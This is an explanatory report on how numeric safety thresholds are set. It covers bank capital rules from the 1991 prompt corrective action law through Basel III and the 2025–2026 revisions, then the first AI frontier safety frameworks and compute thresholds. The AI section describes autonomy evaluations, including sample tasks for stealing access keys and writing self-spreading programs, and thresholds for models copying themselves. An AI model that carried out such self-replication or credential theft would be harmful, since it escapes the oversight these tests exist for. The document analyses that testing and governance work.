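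In 1991 Congress required numerical standards for earnings and loan quality, but it dropped the requirement in 1994 over concerns about the burden on banks. Supervisors then issued broad guidelines that let them decide when to act. During the 1990s they also tried to include concentrated lending in the capital rules, but could not find a reliable measure. The 1991 law lets a supervisor treat an unsafe bank as if it were one capital category lower, after notice and the chance of a hearing. Between January 2006 and March 2010, the OCC used this power twice and the other agencies never used it.

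GAO surveyed 29 researchers, regulators and industry representatives for its 2011 review, and 23 wanted to change the system. The most popular options were to adjust the ratios for each bank's risks, raise all of them, or add another trigger. Of the 28 who answered a question about a trigger based on the quality of a bank's assets, 26 thought it would help. The FDIC replied that triggers other than capital seemed more likely to have unintended consequences. Supervisors also expected banks to find ways around any new trigger, and thought their existing powers were enough. The record of late enforcement makes it hard to accept that those powers were enough. *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) proposed an early-warning ratio, based on nonperforming assets, that depositors could check.

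Since 2011 the FDIC has used leading indicators for another purpose, to set large banks' insurance premiums. These indicators measure risky lending and unstable funding. A false alarm raises a bank's premium but does not stop it from paying dividends or opening branches, which may be why these measures met less resistance.

After SVB failed, GAO asked Congress to consider requiring triggers based on unsafe practices, much as it had in 1991. GAO also asked the Federal Reserve to write measurable criteria for when examiners should move from warnings to enforcement. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August 2026 Federal Reserve staff said they were still evaluating their procedures.

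## Bank capital ratios after the 2008 crisis

When the Basel Committee set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent in 1988, it published no estimate of the losses that this much capital would absorb. In 2010, after governments had rescued many large banks in the 2008 crisis, the committee raised its requirements and published much of the analysis behind them, so outsiders can compare the new numbers with the evidence.

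### Banks' own risk weights

Basel II, the committee's 2004 revision of the 1988 rules, kept the 8 percent ratio but let large banks calculate many of their risk weights with their own models. The committee wanted the total amount of capital to stay about the same. When trial calculations suggested that the models would reduce it, the committee multiplied the models' results by 1.06.

The models were meant to replace the crude risk weights of the 1980s, but they also let a bank raise its ratio without adding capital. A bank with $5 of capital and $60 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8.3 percent. If a new model lowers the risk-weighted assets to $40, the ratio rises to 12.5 percent, although the bank's loans and capital have not changed.

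A bank could borrow heavily and still meet the risk-weighted minimum if its assets had low risk weights. The two large Swiss banks, UBS and Credit Suisse, reached record leverage in 2006 while comfortably meeting that minimum. UBS's tier 1 capital was about 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, but its equity was only about 2 percent of its total assets. The Swiss authorities had to rescue UBS in 2008.

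Banks could also buy assets whose official risk weights understated the risk. Matthias Efing studied German banks' holdings of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans. Among securities with the same risk weight, banks short of capital tended to pick those with the highest yields and worst collateral.

### The 4.5 percent minimum

The new rules, Basel III, kept the total minimum at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets but required more of it to be common equity, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The previous minimum for common equity was only about 2 percent. Basel III raised it to 4.5 percent and added a buffer of 2.5 percent, for a total of 7 percent, as shown in the table in the BIS's *Calibration of the Capital Framework*. During the crisis, investors had often disregarded the other kinds of capital when judging whether a bank would survive.

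In the Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010), a working group defined the minimum capital requirement as the capital a bank needs for creditors to regard it as viable. Nobody can observe that amount directly, so the group assumed that creditors want a bank to be able to survive a very bad year, and looked up how bad such years had been.

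Seven countries divided each bank's yearly net income by its risk-weighted assets and ranked the results. Suppose 20 banks report for 20 years, giving 400 results, and the four worst are losses of 9.0, 6.2, 5.1 and 4.4 percent. One percent of 400 is four, so the 99th percentile loss is the fourth worst, 4.4 percent. A bank with that much capital could have absorbed the loss in all but three of the 400 cases.

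Suppose another bank lost 12 percent and failed before it could report. With that bank included, the fourth-worst loss would have been 5.1 percent. Omitting one bank can therefore lower the figure by more than half a percentage point, and the real data did omit some of the losses of failed banks.

For large banks, the 99th percentile of actual results ranged from a loss of 8.66 percent in one country to a profit of 0.89 percent in another. The median was a loss of about 4 percent, or about 5 percent without the country that showed a profit. The data covered only five years in some countries and up to 29 in others. One country measured income over two years instead of one, which made the extreme losses 20 to 35 percent larger.

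The choice of percentile was also a judgement. In a country with 20 large banks, a 99th-percentile loss, which occurs in one bank-year out of 100, will hit one of them every five years on average. The Basel Committee noted that much work on bank capital uses the 99.9th percentile or higher. But most countries had only 200 to 600 observations, and identifying a one-in-1,000 loss takes at least 1,000. When countries reported such high percentiles, the figure was usually their single worst result.

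Beverly Hirtle, the Federal Reserve economist who chaired the working group, concludes in *How Were the Basel 3 Minimum Capital Requirements Calibrated?* (2011) that 4.5 percent is "consistent with" covering a high percentile of past losses. She adds that the new rules would probably increase risk-weighted assets, so 4.5 percent would mean more capital than it did under the old rules. Her claim seems right, but 4 or 6 percent would also have been consistent with the data. The working group said that its report should inform the choice of level, not prejudge it.

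### The 2.5 percent buffer

The buffer is meant to absorb losses in a crisis so that the bank stays above the minimum. A bank may use it, but must then limit dividends, share repurchases and bonuses. A bank with common equity of 6.5 percent, for instance, must retain at least 40 percent of its profits, and a bank at 5 percent must retain all of them. In 2008 some banks kept paying dividends as their losses grew, possibly because they feared that a cut would make them look weak.

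The working group had better data for the buffer, because it could look at what banks had lost in real crises. It collected the results of 73 large banks in 14 countries from the middle of 2007 to the end of 2009. Over the whole period, 53 of the banks made a profit. Among the 20 that didn't, the median loss before tax was 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, the mean was 4.6 percent, and the worst was nearly 26 percent.

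These figures understate peak losses, since a bank could lose heavily in 2008 and recover in 2009. For 17 loss-making banks with more detailed data, the median loss over the worst run of quarters was 3.2 percent and the mean 5.4 percent. Banks had typically lost 4 to 5 percent in earlier severe crises, such as those in Scandinavia and South Korea, and 1 to 3 percent in milder ones.

Hirtle (2011), in *Using Crisis Losses to Calibrate a Regulatory Capital Buffer*, puts typical crisis losses at 3 to 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, above the standard buffer of 2.5 percent. She compares them with a buffer of 2.5 to 5 percent, because national authorities can add up to 2.5 points when credit is growing too fast. She also relies on the increase in risk-weighted assets under the new rules, which makes the same loss a smaller percentage. If risk-weighted assets rise by a fifth, a 3 percent loss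 becomes 2.5 percent. They would have to more than double for a 5.5 percent loss to fit within the standard buffer.

The standard buffer therefore covers a fairly ordinary crisis loss. It equals the median loss of the 20 unprofitable banks, so, ignoring the change in definitions, about half of them would have used all of it. The working group also estimated that banks would have needed capital of 7 to 12 percent of risk-weighted assets to absorb their losses and keep lending a reasonable amount, although the estimate depended heavily on what amount the group considered reasonable.

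### The cost of a crisis and the cost of credit

A separate group weighed the costs and benefits of capital for the whole economy. In the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010), the yearly net benefit of a higher ratio is

(fall in the yearly chance of a crisis × cost of a crisis) − output lost because credit costs more.

The group started with two lists of banking crises in the committee's member countries since 1985. One list had 34 crises and the other had 24, which works out to a 4 to 5 percent chance of a crisis in any given country and year. The group then used six models to estimate how this chance would fall if banks held more capital.

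The group collected published estimates of the cost of a crisis. The median loss was 19 percent of one year's output in studies that assumed the economy fully recovers, 158 percent in those that allowed for permanent damage, and 63 percent across all comparable studies. A loss of 63 percent is equivalent to output staying 3 percent lower forever, with future losses discounted at 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 2.5 percent, the same permanent drop would equal a loss of 123 percent.

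On the other side, the group estimated that each extra percentage point in the capital ratio raises loan interest rates by 0.13 percentage points and permanently lowers output by 0.09 percent. The results in the table exclude the effect of new rules on liquid assets. "Capital ratio" here means tangible common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets, under the old definitions.

| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Output lost to dearer credit | Net benefit if a crisis costs 19% | Net benefit if it costs 63% | Net benefit if it costs 158% |
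|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09% | 0.20% | 0.87% | 2.32% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27% | **0.33%** | 1.71% | 4.70% |
| 12% | 0.7% | 0.45% | 0.27% | 1.94% | 5.54% |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54% | 0.21% | **1.96%** | 5.73% |
| 14% | 0.4% | 0.63% | 0.15% | 1.95% | 5.84% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72% | 0.08% | 1.92% | **5.90%** |

Raising the capital ratio from 7 to 10 percent cuts the annual chance of a crisis by 3.2 percentage points. If a crisis costs 63 percent of a year's output, that reduction is worth about 2 percent of output a year. More expensive credit lowers output by 0.27 percent, so the net benefit is about 1.7 percent of output a year.

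The best capital ratio is the one beyond which another percentage point costs more than it is worth. Raising the ratio from 12 to 13 percent costs 0.09 percent of output and cuts the chance of a crisis by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth 0.13 percent of output under the middle estimate of crisis damage. The next point is worth only 0.06 percent, so the net benefit peaks at 13 percent, though anything from 12 to 14 percent is nearly as good. If crises do no lasting damage, the peak is at 10 percent, and if they do great damage, the net benefit is still rising at 15 percent.

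The group put less weight on the highest estimates of damage, because a long slump after a crisis may have other causes. It was also cautious about the cost of credit, assuming that shareholders would still demand a return of about 15 percent and that borrowers would pay the full added cost. But a bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. If they want 10 percent, loan rates rise by only 0.07 percentage points for each added point of capital.

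The best capital ratio depends heavily on how much output is lost per point of capital, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.35 percent across the 13 economic models the group used. With the middle estimate of crisis costs and the rounded probabilities in the table, a loss of 0.35 percent puts the best ratio at about 9 percent, and a loss of 0.02 percent puts it somewhere above 15 percent.

### Estimates from 10 to 34 percent

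Later estimates have mostly been higher than the 2010 one.

| Source | Capital it favours | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III, as adopted | 7% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Basel Committee's 2010 study | 10%, about 13%, or over 15% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Bank of England, 2015 | 14% (tier 1) | Risk-weighted assets |
| Money and Banking's reading of the 2010 study | At least 16% | Risk-weighted assets |
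| Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis | 24% | Risk-weighted assets |
| Begenau and Landvoigt | About 17% | Total assets |

*Setting Bank Capital Requirements*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking, gives the last three figures. It also says that for American banks, a ratio to risk-weighted assets is about twice the equivalent ratio to total assets. Begenau and Landvoigt's 17 percent of total assets is therefore roughly 34 percent of risk-weighted assets, even though their model allows risky lending to move from banks to less regulated firms.

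The blog's claim that costs and benefits in the 2010 study "balance" at 16 percent or more probably refers to the ratio at which total cost equals total benefit. If crises do no lasting damage, that happens at about 16 percent, but the net benefit is largest at 10 percent, so the break-even ratio is not a good target.

Some of the other differences come from what each author wanted capital to do. The Minneapolis plan aimed to end government rescues of large banks, which takes more capital than making crises reasonably rare. The Bank of England arrived at 14 percent, lower than most academic studies, because it also expected better supervision and a credible way to wind up a failing bank. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) explains that the figure would have been materially higher without them.

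Comparing the 7 percent in Basel III directly with these estimates exaggerates how low it is. The 2010 study counted all the capital banks hold, and most hold more than they must. The largest banks also have a surcharge. Suppose a bank has a surcharge of 1.5 points and holds another 2 points above its requirement, for a total of 10.5 percent. If the new rules raised its risk-weighted assets by a fifth, this equals 12.6 percent on the study's scale, close to the middle estimate. A smaller bank without the surcharge would be at 10.8 percent.

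### Bargaining over the level and the timetable

Less is known about the 2010 negotiations than about those of the 1980s, partly because the BIS keeps most of its records closed for 30 years. In July 2010 one country, reportedly Germany, withheld its agreement until it knew the level of the ratios and the timetable. The central bank governors and heads of supervision settled both in September.

Banks had campaigned against the reforms. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, forecast in June that the reforms would make output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 percent lower by 2015. Regulators responded in August with two studies, including the one on long-term costs and benefits. According to American Banker's *Reports Dispute Claims New Basel Standards Will Hurt Economy*, Mario Draghi, who chaired the Financial Stability Board, said the costs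 were manageable, "especially with the appropriate phase-in arrangements".

Banks had until 2015 to reach the 4.5 percent minimum and until 2019 to build the whole buffer. The regulators' own analysis does little to justify such a long wait. It found that a phase-in of more than four years made little difference to output (Langton 2010, *Benefits of increased capital and liquidity requirements for banks outweigh costs*). The extra time was probably a concession to banks that preferred to build capital from profits instead of selling new shares, and to the governments that spoke for them.

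Seven percent was also the study's estimate of what banks had held on average before the reforms. Stricter definitions meant that banks needed more capital to reach the same number, so the reforms did not repeat what happened in 1988. By mid-2019 the common equity of the world's 100 or so largest banks had risen from under 3 percent of total assets to 6 percent, according to Money and Banking. But neither the loss data nor the cost-benefit model points to 7 percent in particular. Most likely, the evidence persuaded governors to demand a large increase, and bargaining determined its size.

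### The leverage ratio as a backstop

Basel III still relied on risk weights, so the committee added a leverage ratio that does not use them. Under this rule, a bank's tier 1 capital must be at least 3 percent of its total exposures, including guarantees and other commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet.

The leverage ratio matters when a bank's average risk weight is low. Under Basel III, a bank needs tier 1 capital of 8.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, including the buffer. A bank with $100 of exposures and an average risk weight of 50 percent therefore needs $4.25, which already exceeds the $3 required by the leverage ratio. If the bank's model lowers the average weight to 30 percent, the risk-weighted requirement falls to $2.55, but the bank must still hold $3 to meet the leverage ratio.

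The crisis gave regulators good reason to want such a backstop. The Basel Committee compared banks that failed or needed rescuing with banks that did not. In countries without an existing leverage rule, tier 1 capital at the end of 2006 had averaged 2.8 percent of total assets at the troubled banks and 5.3 percent at the others. Risk-weighted ratios hardly distinguished the two groups. (Only six troubled banks were in this comparison, but a larger sample gave similar results.)

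The level had much weaker support. The working group looked for a leverage ratio that would have separated troubled banks from the rest, and found candidates between 3 and 5 percent. A level qualified if it put at least half of each group on the correct side, about what tossing a coin would achieve. The group called this standard "admittedly arbitrary" and said the data would not support a stricter one. The governors had announced 3 percent in July 2010, before the group published its results.

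Later tests confirmed that banks' models could not be accepted without checking. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* describes an exercise in which 30 banks calculated risk weights for the same imaginary loans. For one set of mortgages, the average weight ranged from 5 to 80 percent across all the banks, and from 14 to 31 percent across the middle half. At a 7 percent capital requirement, one bank would need $0.36 of capital for $100 of these mortgages and another would need $5.61. Some of this variation is honest disagreement, since banks had seen different losses in their own countries, but the variation means that two banks with the same capital ratio may differ greatly in strength.

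In 2017 the committee therefore set a floor. A bank's own models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give. Money and Banking argued that this made the rules even more complicated and that requiring more capital, as Sweden had done, would be better. Swedish supervisors required the country's four large banks to hold common equity of 19 to 24 percent of risk-weighted assets.

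### Lower requirements in 2025 and 2026

The United States had set a stricter leverage ratio for its largest banking groups, adding a 2-point buffer to the 3 percent minimum. On 25 November 2025 regulators replaced that buffer with one equal to half of each group's surcharge for systemic importance, according to *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). A group with a surcharge of 2 percent now needs a leverage ratio of 4 percent instead of 5. The change took effect on 1 April 2026.

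Regulators said the old leverage rule discouraged safe business such as trading US government bonds. These bonds have a risk weight of zero, but the leverage rule required $5 of capital for every $100 of them. When the leverage rule requires more capital than the risk-weighted rule, a bank has a reason to swap safe assets for riskier ones that earn more. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025) estimates that capital requirements for banking groups as a whole will fall by less than 2 percent. Requirements for the banks inside the groups will fall further, though the groups generally can't pay the freed capital out to shareholders.

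The industry welcomed the change. Greg Baer, the head of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, said it would help bond markets in times of stress and leave banks "exceedingly well capitalized" (FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*). The Federal Reserve's board approved it by 5 votes to 2 (Particle.news' *U.S. Regulators Finalize eSLR Recalibration for Big Banks, Effective 2026*). The argument about government bonds is sound but incomplete, because a low risk weight accounts only for the risk that the borrower won't pay. Silicon Valley Bank failed largely because rising interest rates cut the value of bonds that were unlikely to default.

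A week later the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for tier 1 capital across the banking system from 14 to 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. It was the first cut the Bank had made, and *UK loosens bank capital requirements in pro-growth move* (Gerace, 2025) describes it as an attempt to boost growth. The Bank's main reasons were that banks' average risk weights had fallen, some banks had become less important to the system, and supervisors were getting better at measuring risk.

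The first of these reasons is questionable. Lower risk weights had already reduced the capital implied by the old 14 percent benchmark by about £60 billion. The Bank regards this as desirable flexibility because banks had moved into safer assets. If so, the ratio already reflected the lower risk, and it is not obvious why the benchmark should fall too. If risk weights fell partly because of optimistic models, there is even less reason to lower the benchmark.

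The Bank acknowledged that 13 percent was towards the lower end of its own range for maximising growth and at the lower end of the academic estimates. It also expected actual requirements to fall to about 13 percent in January 2027, when it brings in the last part of Basel III, so the new benchmark matches the rules already planned. In a separate financial stability report published the same day, it said that risks had increased during 2025 (Newsquawk's *BoE FSR (Dec)* (2025)).

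Lower risk weights have also made the leverage ratio, which was meant to be a backstop, the binding requirement for three of the seven major British banks. The Bank of England is reviewing the ratio. It may be too strict for banks with safe assets, or it may be working as intended by limiting how far risk weights can reduce capital. The Bank has said it will examine how much of the change reflects lower risk.

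The largest American revision also concerns the last part of Basel III. In 2023, regulators proposed a version that they expected to raise large banks' requirements by about 16 percent overall. After what the law firm Debevoise (2026) calls a "significant backlash", they published a new draft in March 2026 that would lower requirements. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) shows that the new draft generally applies to banks with more than $700 billion of assets, while the 2023 version applied in full to those with at least $100 billion.

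Estimates of the cut vary. *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (Aschettino and Pippett) gives 4.8 percent for the largest banks, 5.2 percent for large regional banks and 7.8 percent for smaller ones, or $87.7 billion in total. *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (Roundtable Weekly, 2026) gives 2.4 percent for the largest banks, probably because it leaves out some of the related changes. One of those changes was a reform of the Federal Reserve's stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in a hypothetical recession and help set their buffers. The board approved the reform 6 to 1 on 30 September, and the Fed will now average banks' results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026).

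One stated aim of the March package was to increase lending, according to OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The US record only modestly supports the idea that lower requirements would do this. Money and Banking found that total credit to households and non-financial businesses stayed at about 150 percent of GDP from 2013 to 2019, while capital requirements were rising, and that banks' share of it grew. Low interest rates may have helped, so this doesn't prove that higher requirements are costless, but it suggests that cutting them by a few percent will have a small effect on lending.

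*The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve has scheduled a vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, told Congress at the start of the month that finishing the rules would give banks more certainty for long-term planning (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). That is a good reason to stop revising the requirements, but finalizing higher requirements would give banks the same certainty.

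## The first AI capability thresholds, 2023 and 2024

When the Basel Committee raised its capital ratios in 2010, it could look up how much banks had lost in earlier crises. The AI developers who wrote the first capability thresholds had no such record, and Anthropic (2023) likened the work to "building the airplane while flying it". No AI model had caused a catastrophe, and the models that worried the developers did not exist yet.

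Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

### If-then commitments

All three documents are built around if-then commitments. As Karnofsky (2024) defines them, if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its plans if necessary. Anthropic credited the idea of turning such commitments into company policy to ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities.

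One argument for these commitments is that people who disagree about AI can still agree on them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that a company or government doesn't have to believe major risks are imminent, only that certain abilities would call for certain safeguards if they ever appeared. Someone who thinks no model will help build a biological weapon before 2050 can sign, expecting no burden until then.

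Another reason for Anthropic was that it did not want to rule out models powerful enough to be dangerous, because they may also be very useful, perhaps even for preventing catastrophes. It promised to pause training if a warning sign appeared before its safeguards were ready, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The US rules for weak banks have the same conditional form, but Congress wrote them and a supervisor enforces them. In a frontier safety framework, the developer writes the threshold, runs the test, judges the result and can amend the document. The argument from agreement also has a drawback. If signing requires no sacrifice because the danger seems remote, the signature is weak evidence of what the company will do when the danger is close.

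### One threshold from each framework

Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

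OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) listed "critical capability levels" for cybersecurity, autonomy, biosecurity and AI research.

The table takes one threshold from each and shows the five choices that any numeric threshold requires.

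| Choice | Anthropic: autonomous replication | OpenAI: "high" CBRN risk | Google DeepMind: help for amateurs with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Death or severe harm of many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm from a biological attack |
| Proxy | Success on computer tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours | Help given to someone with basic training in a relevant field | Help given to a non-expert who wants to develop a known biological threat |
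| Level | Half of the tasks | "Meaningfully improved assistance" | "Significantly enabling" |
| Test procedure | Five sample tasks, ten tries at each | Sample tests with the results left as "X%" | "Early warning evaluations", still to be written |
| Consequence | Pause training unless security measures are ready | No deployment until safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" | A response plan, which may mean a pause or more precise tests |

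(OpenAI's "high" level also had a second route, a model that enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat.)

Of the three thresholds, only Anthropic's set its level with a number. The other two depended on words such as "significantly", so two careful testers could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed them. Anthropic's separate threshold for misuse was also defined in words. Google DeepMind described several grades of security and deployment safeguards but had not yet decided which grade each capability required.

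OpenAI's scale for persuasion describes four levels in words. A model's writing could be as persuasive as a low-quality article, a typical op-ed, or a "country-wide change agent", and at the top level it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The levels are in a sensible order, but nobody has a unit for measuring how much more persuasive one is than another.

OpenAI gave a short reason for every level, which the radiation committees did not always do. For example, it wrote that letting people with basic training create CBRN threats would be a major increase in accessibility. That explains why the ability is worrying, but not why the line falls at an introductory undergraduate course instead of, say, a master's degree. OpenAI itself called its levels and thresholds "speculative".

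Google DeepMind came closest to describing a method for choosing thresholds. It identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then looked for the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways. This ties the threshold to a harm, although someone still has to decide how much help from a model counts as "significant".

Critics soon argued that some of the thresholds were too high. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad the framework existed but found it vague. He thought a mistake could be fatal by the time a model reached "critical". IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* suggested starting from a stated yearly probability of harm, which none of the three frameworks did.

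### Pass marks and test intervals

Most of the numbers in these frameworks are in the test procedures, and Anthropic's autonomy test has the most. Its five sample tasks included building a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal users' access keys, writing a program that spreads itself across poorly protected computers, and adding a feature to open-source software. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and crossed the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks, which means three out of five. Each try could use about $1,000 of computation, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time.

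Anthropic counted a single success in ten tries as a pass because, it reasoned, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often without great effort. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each try at every task would pass any one task about 65 percent of the time and cross the threshold about 77 percent of the time. With a 5 percent chance, it would cross the threshold about 32 percent of the time. The rule is therefore fairly strict, but a model near the threshold could cross it or fall short by luck.

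The 50 percent pass mark has a weaker justification. Anthropic described it as conservative and meant to leave a safety buffer, but the same could be said of 40 or 60 percent. The document is also unclear about what the mark represents. Under its definition of level 3, scoring 50 percent counts as having the dangerous ability, but under its testing rules such marks are early warnings set somewhat below the danger. The tasks were also placeholders that Anthropic expected to change substantially.

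All three developers also tied testing during training to growth in a model's effective compute, which is roughly the computation needed to reach the same ability without better training methods. OpenAI promised to test whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic promised to test whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind aimed to test whenever it grew sixfold. Anthropic later estimated that computation for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8, for total growth of about twelvefold a year. At that pace, the tests would be roughly three, seven and nine months apart, respectively.

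Anthropic tied its fourfold testing interval to a sixfold safety buffer. Suppose the warning test goes off at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model tested at 0.99 units doesn't set off the warning. The next test, at just under 4 units, does, and the model is still below the dangerous level. With an eightfold interval, the model would have passed 6 units before the next test. The logic is sound, and it explains why the buffer should be larger than the interval. But it works only if the warning test goes off at a sixth of the dangerous level, and nobody knew how to check whether it would.

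Some other numbers appear only as examples of levels defined in words. OpenAI suggested "2x time saved" on important hacking tasks as a sign of medium cyber risk. Google DeepMind described a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, "e.g. improving the pace of algorithmic progress by 3X".

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied more openly on a benchmark. Its policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), set a threshold of 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a Magic model scored higher, the company would have to add a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities to the policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. If the tests weren't ready, Magic would stop development.

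A public benchmark score has the advantage that anyone can check it, but it measures ordinary programming skill, which is only distantly related to the harm. METR groups Magic with companies that had not yet built a leading model and planned to test for dangers only once their models approached the best available. The 50 percent mark was therefore probably an estimate of when Magic would catch up with its competitors.

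### Anthropic's first revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October, removed several of the original numbers. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the separate three-month deadline to six months, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to test well.

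The pass mark on autonomous tasks became a "checkpoint" at which Anthropic would investigate further, and no longer triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. The first numeric capability threshold was therefore a stopgap, and it lasted 13 months. Anthropic now believed that these abilities did not require level 3 safeguards. That may well be right, since a model that can do a few hours of programming is still far from surviving on its own.

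Anthropic now required a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of a fixed set of tests. This was a reasonable change, because fixed tests can miss a new danger or trigger too early, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to check. They can see whether a model passed three tasks out of five, but they may disagree about whether a written case is convincing.

A model would reach the new weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use CBRN weapons. Testers were to compare what such people could do with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic admitted in a footnote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Instead, it kept a list of worrying abilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with bodies such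 as government AI safety institutes. Withholding the list is reasonable because it could help someone make a weapon, but the public then cannot judge the evidence, as with the company letters behind some workplace chemical limits.

The new threshold for AI research is the one number in these early documents that an outsider can recalculate. One way for a model to cross it was to speed up AI progress so much that the world's best model gained two years' worth of effective compute in one year. Anthropic estimated the normal yearly gain from three factors:

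4.2 (more computation) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35.

Two years of that in one is 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

The first two factors came from published research, but Anthropic labelled the third an "informal estimate". If the third factor were 2, the threshold would be about 550, and if it were 4, about 2,200. Anthropic therefore had at least rough evidence for the normal pace of progress, but setting the threshold at twice that pace, rather than one and a half or three times, was a judgement.

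### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the UK and South Korean governments brought this practice of a few companies closer to a norm. Their *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 organizations that promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu, as well as the three that already had one.

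Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Each company was also supposed to explain how it chose its thresholds, and to set them with input from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate.

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to have thresholds but did not agree on what the thresholds should be or what they should measure. A company could base its thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, the quality of its safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model, as long as it was possible to tell whether a model had crossed them. Bank supervisors, by contrast, had agreed on a number in 1988 and then bargained over what counted towards it.

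Twenty-seven nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

The promise to publish had some effect. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found only three detailed frameworks that August. By March 2025 METR counted twelve, nine of which contained capability thresholds. It also reported that there was still no consensus on how to determine an acceptable level of risk, so the promised explanations could not rely on an agreed method.

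### 10^26 and 10^25

Governments also set thresholds, based on the number of operations used to train a model, which is much easier to measure than its capabilities. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. In December 2023, European Union negotiators agreed on an AI Act that presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

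Developers often keep their training computation secret. The figures below are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, except those for GPT-3 and Llama 3.1, which OpenAI and Meta published themselves.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
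| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | Several times 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The American figure was about five times the computation used to train the strongest model then on sale, and the European figure was about half that computation. Neither law derives its figure from an estimate of harm, but the surrounding record suggests where each came from.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, used 10^26 as an example of a possible cut-off. That month, leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, several of which covered only models more powerful than any already released. A threshold of 10^26 has much the same effect. Officials probably wanted notice of the next generation of models and chose the first round number that excluded the current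 one.

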